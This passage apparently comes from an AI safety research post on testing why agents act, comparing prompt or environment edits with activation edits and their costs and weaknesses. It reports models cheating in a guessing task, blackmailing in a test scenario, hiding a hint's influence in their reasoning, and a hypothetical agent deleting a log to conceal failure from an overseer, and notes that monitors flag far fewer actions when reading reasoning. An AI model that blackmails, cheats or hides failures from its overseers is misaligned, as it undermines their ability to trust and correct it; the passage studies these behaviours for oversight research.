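Even when the text influences the decision, it may not state the prediction. Macar and colleagues told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected reasoning texts that reached this answer without mentioning the professor. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with the opening sentences of one of these texts. The model gave the professor's answer more often as they included more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices throughout the text, including how often the model stopped to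 reconsider, so an experimenter would have had to replace most of the text to remove the hint's influence.

A decision can also form before the text mentions it. In the number-guessing task, Kimi K2.5 cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. Aditya and Gerson took the opening of one of those six runs, which discussed the rules but didn't mention cheating, and had the model continue from it. The model cheated in 25 of 29 continuations. Probes that predicted tool calls before any reasoning also suggest that some decisions form early, at least on easy questions.

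Written reasoning can mislead investigators too. Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions, but for 44 of those, a natural language autoencoder's readings suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. A monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when investigators removed the reasoning.

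The argument from necessity also weakens as models get better at solving problems without written reasoning, which Lindsey reports for Claude Mythos 5.2. Text is still a good place to start looking for long-range predictions, but not finding them there is weak evidence that the agent never made them.

### How the two kinds of test can check each other

Changing a prompt or editing activations can alter an agent's goals as well as its beliefs. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a version of the blackmail test whose prompt told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction cut blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. The threat was still in place, but the model may have cared less about its goals or thought about them less.

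Both methods can also make an agent suspect that it is being tested. In the funding task, runs where the model mentioned a possible test had almost the same disclosure rate as other runs, but this comparison misses any suspicion the model didn't write down.

Long runs take a lot of compute to repeat with either method. The reasoning texts in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so continuing one text 100 times from every sentence would take about 30 million tokens. Doing the same from every step of a 200-step, 200,000-token task would take about two billion. The experimenter can avoid most of this by stopping each continuation after the next command, but would then miss later effects. A faithful replay also needs a copy of the agent's files from the step where it starts, and live websites may have changed since the original run.

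Other weaknesses are specific to one method. An activation edit can miss a copy of the prediction or push the network into an unnatural state. A text edit avoids these problems, but the agent may ignore the new text or explain it away, as Mythos 5 often did. Using both methods on the log example would therefore be more informative than using either alone. The environment edit would add the information that the overseer has a copy of the log, and the activation edit would change the agent's prediction that deletion will hide the failure.

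| | Activation edit stops the deletion | Activation edit has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment edit stops the deletion** | Concealment was probably a reason, and the edit reached the prediction | The activation edit may have missed a copy, or the new text may have changed the agent's goals |
| **Environment edit has no effect** | The agent may not have believed the new text, or the activation edit may have disturbed something else | Concealment was probably not necessary for the deletion, if both edits changed what the agent expected |

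When the results disagree, the experimenter can patch activations from the run with the new text into the original run, a few tokens and layers at a time. If a small patch reproduces most of the change in behaviour, the new text probably takes effect at those tokens and layers. The experimenter can then use the usual controls for an activation edit to check whether the patch also changed the agent's goals. If only a patch across many steps works, the prediction is probably spread out or recomputed, and the environment edit is the more practical test.
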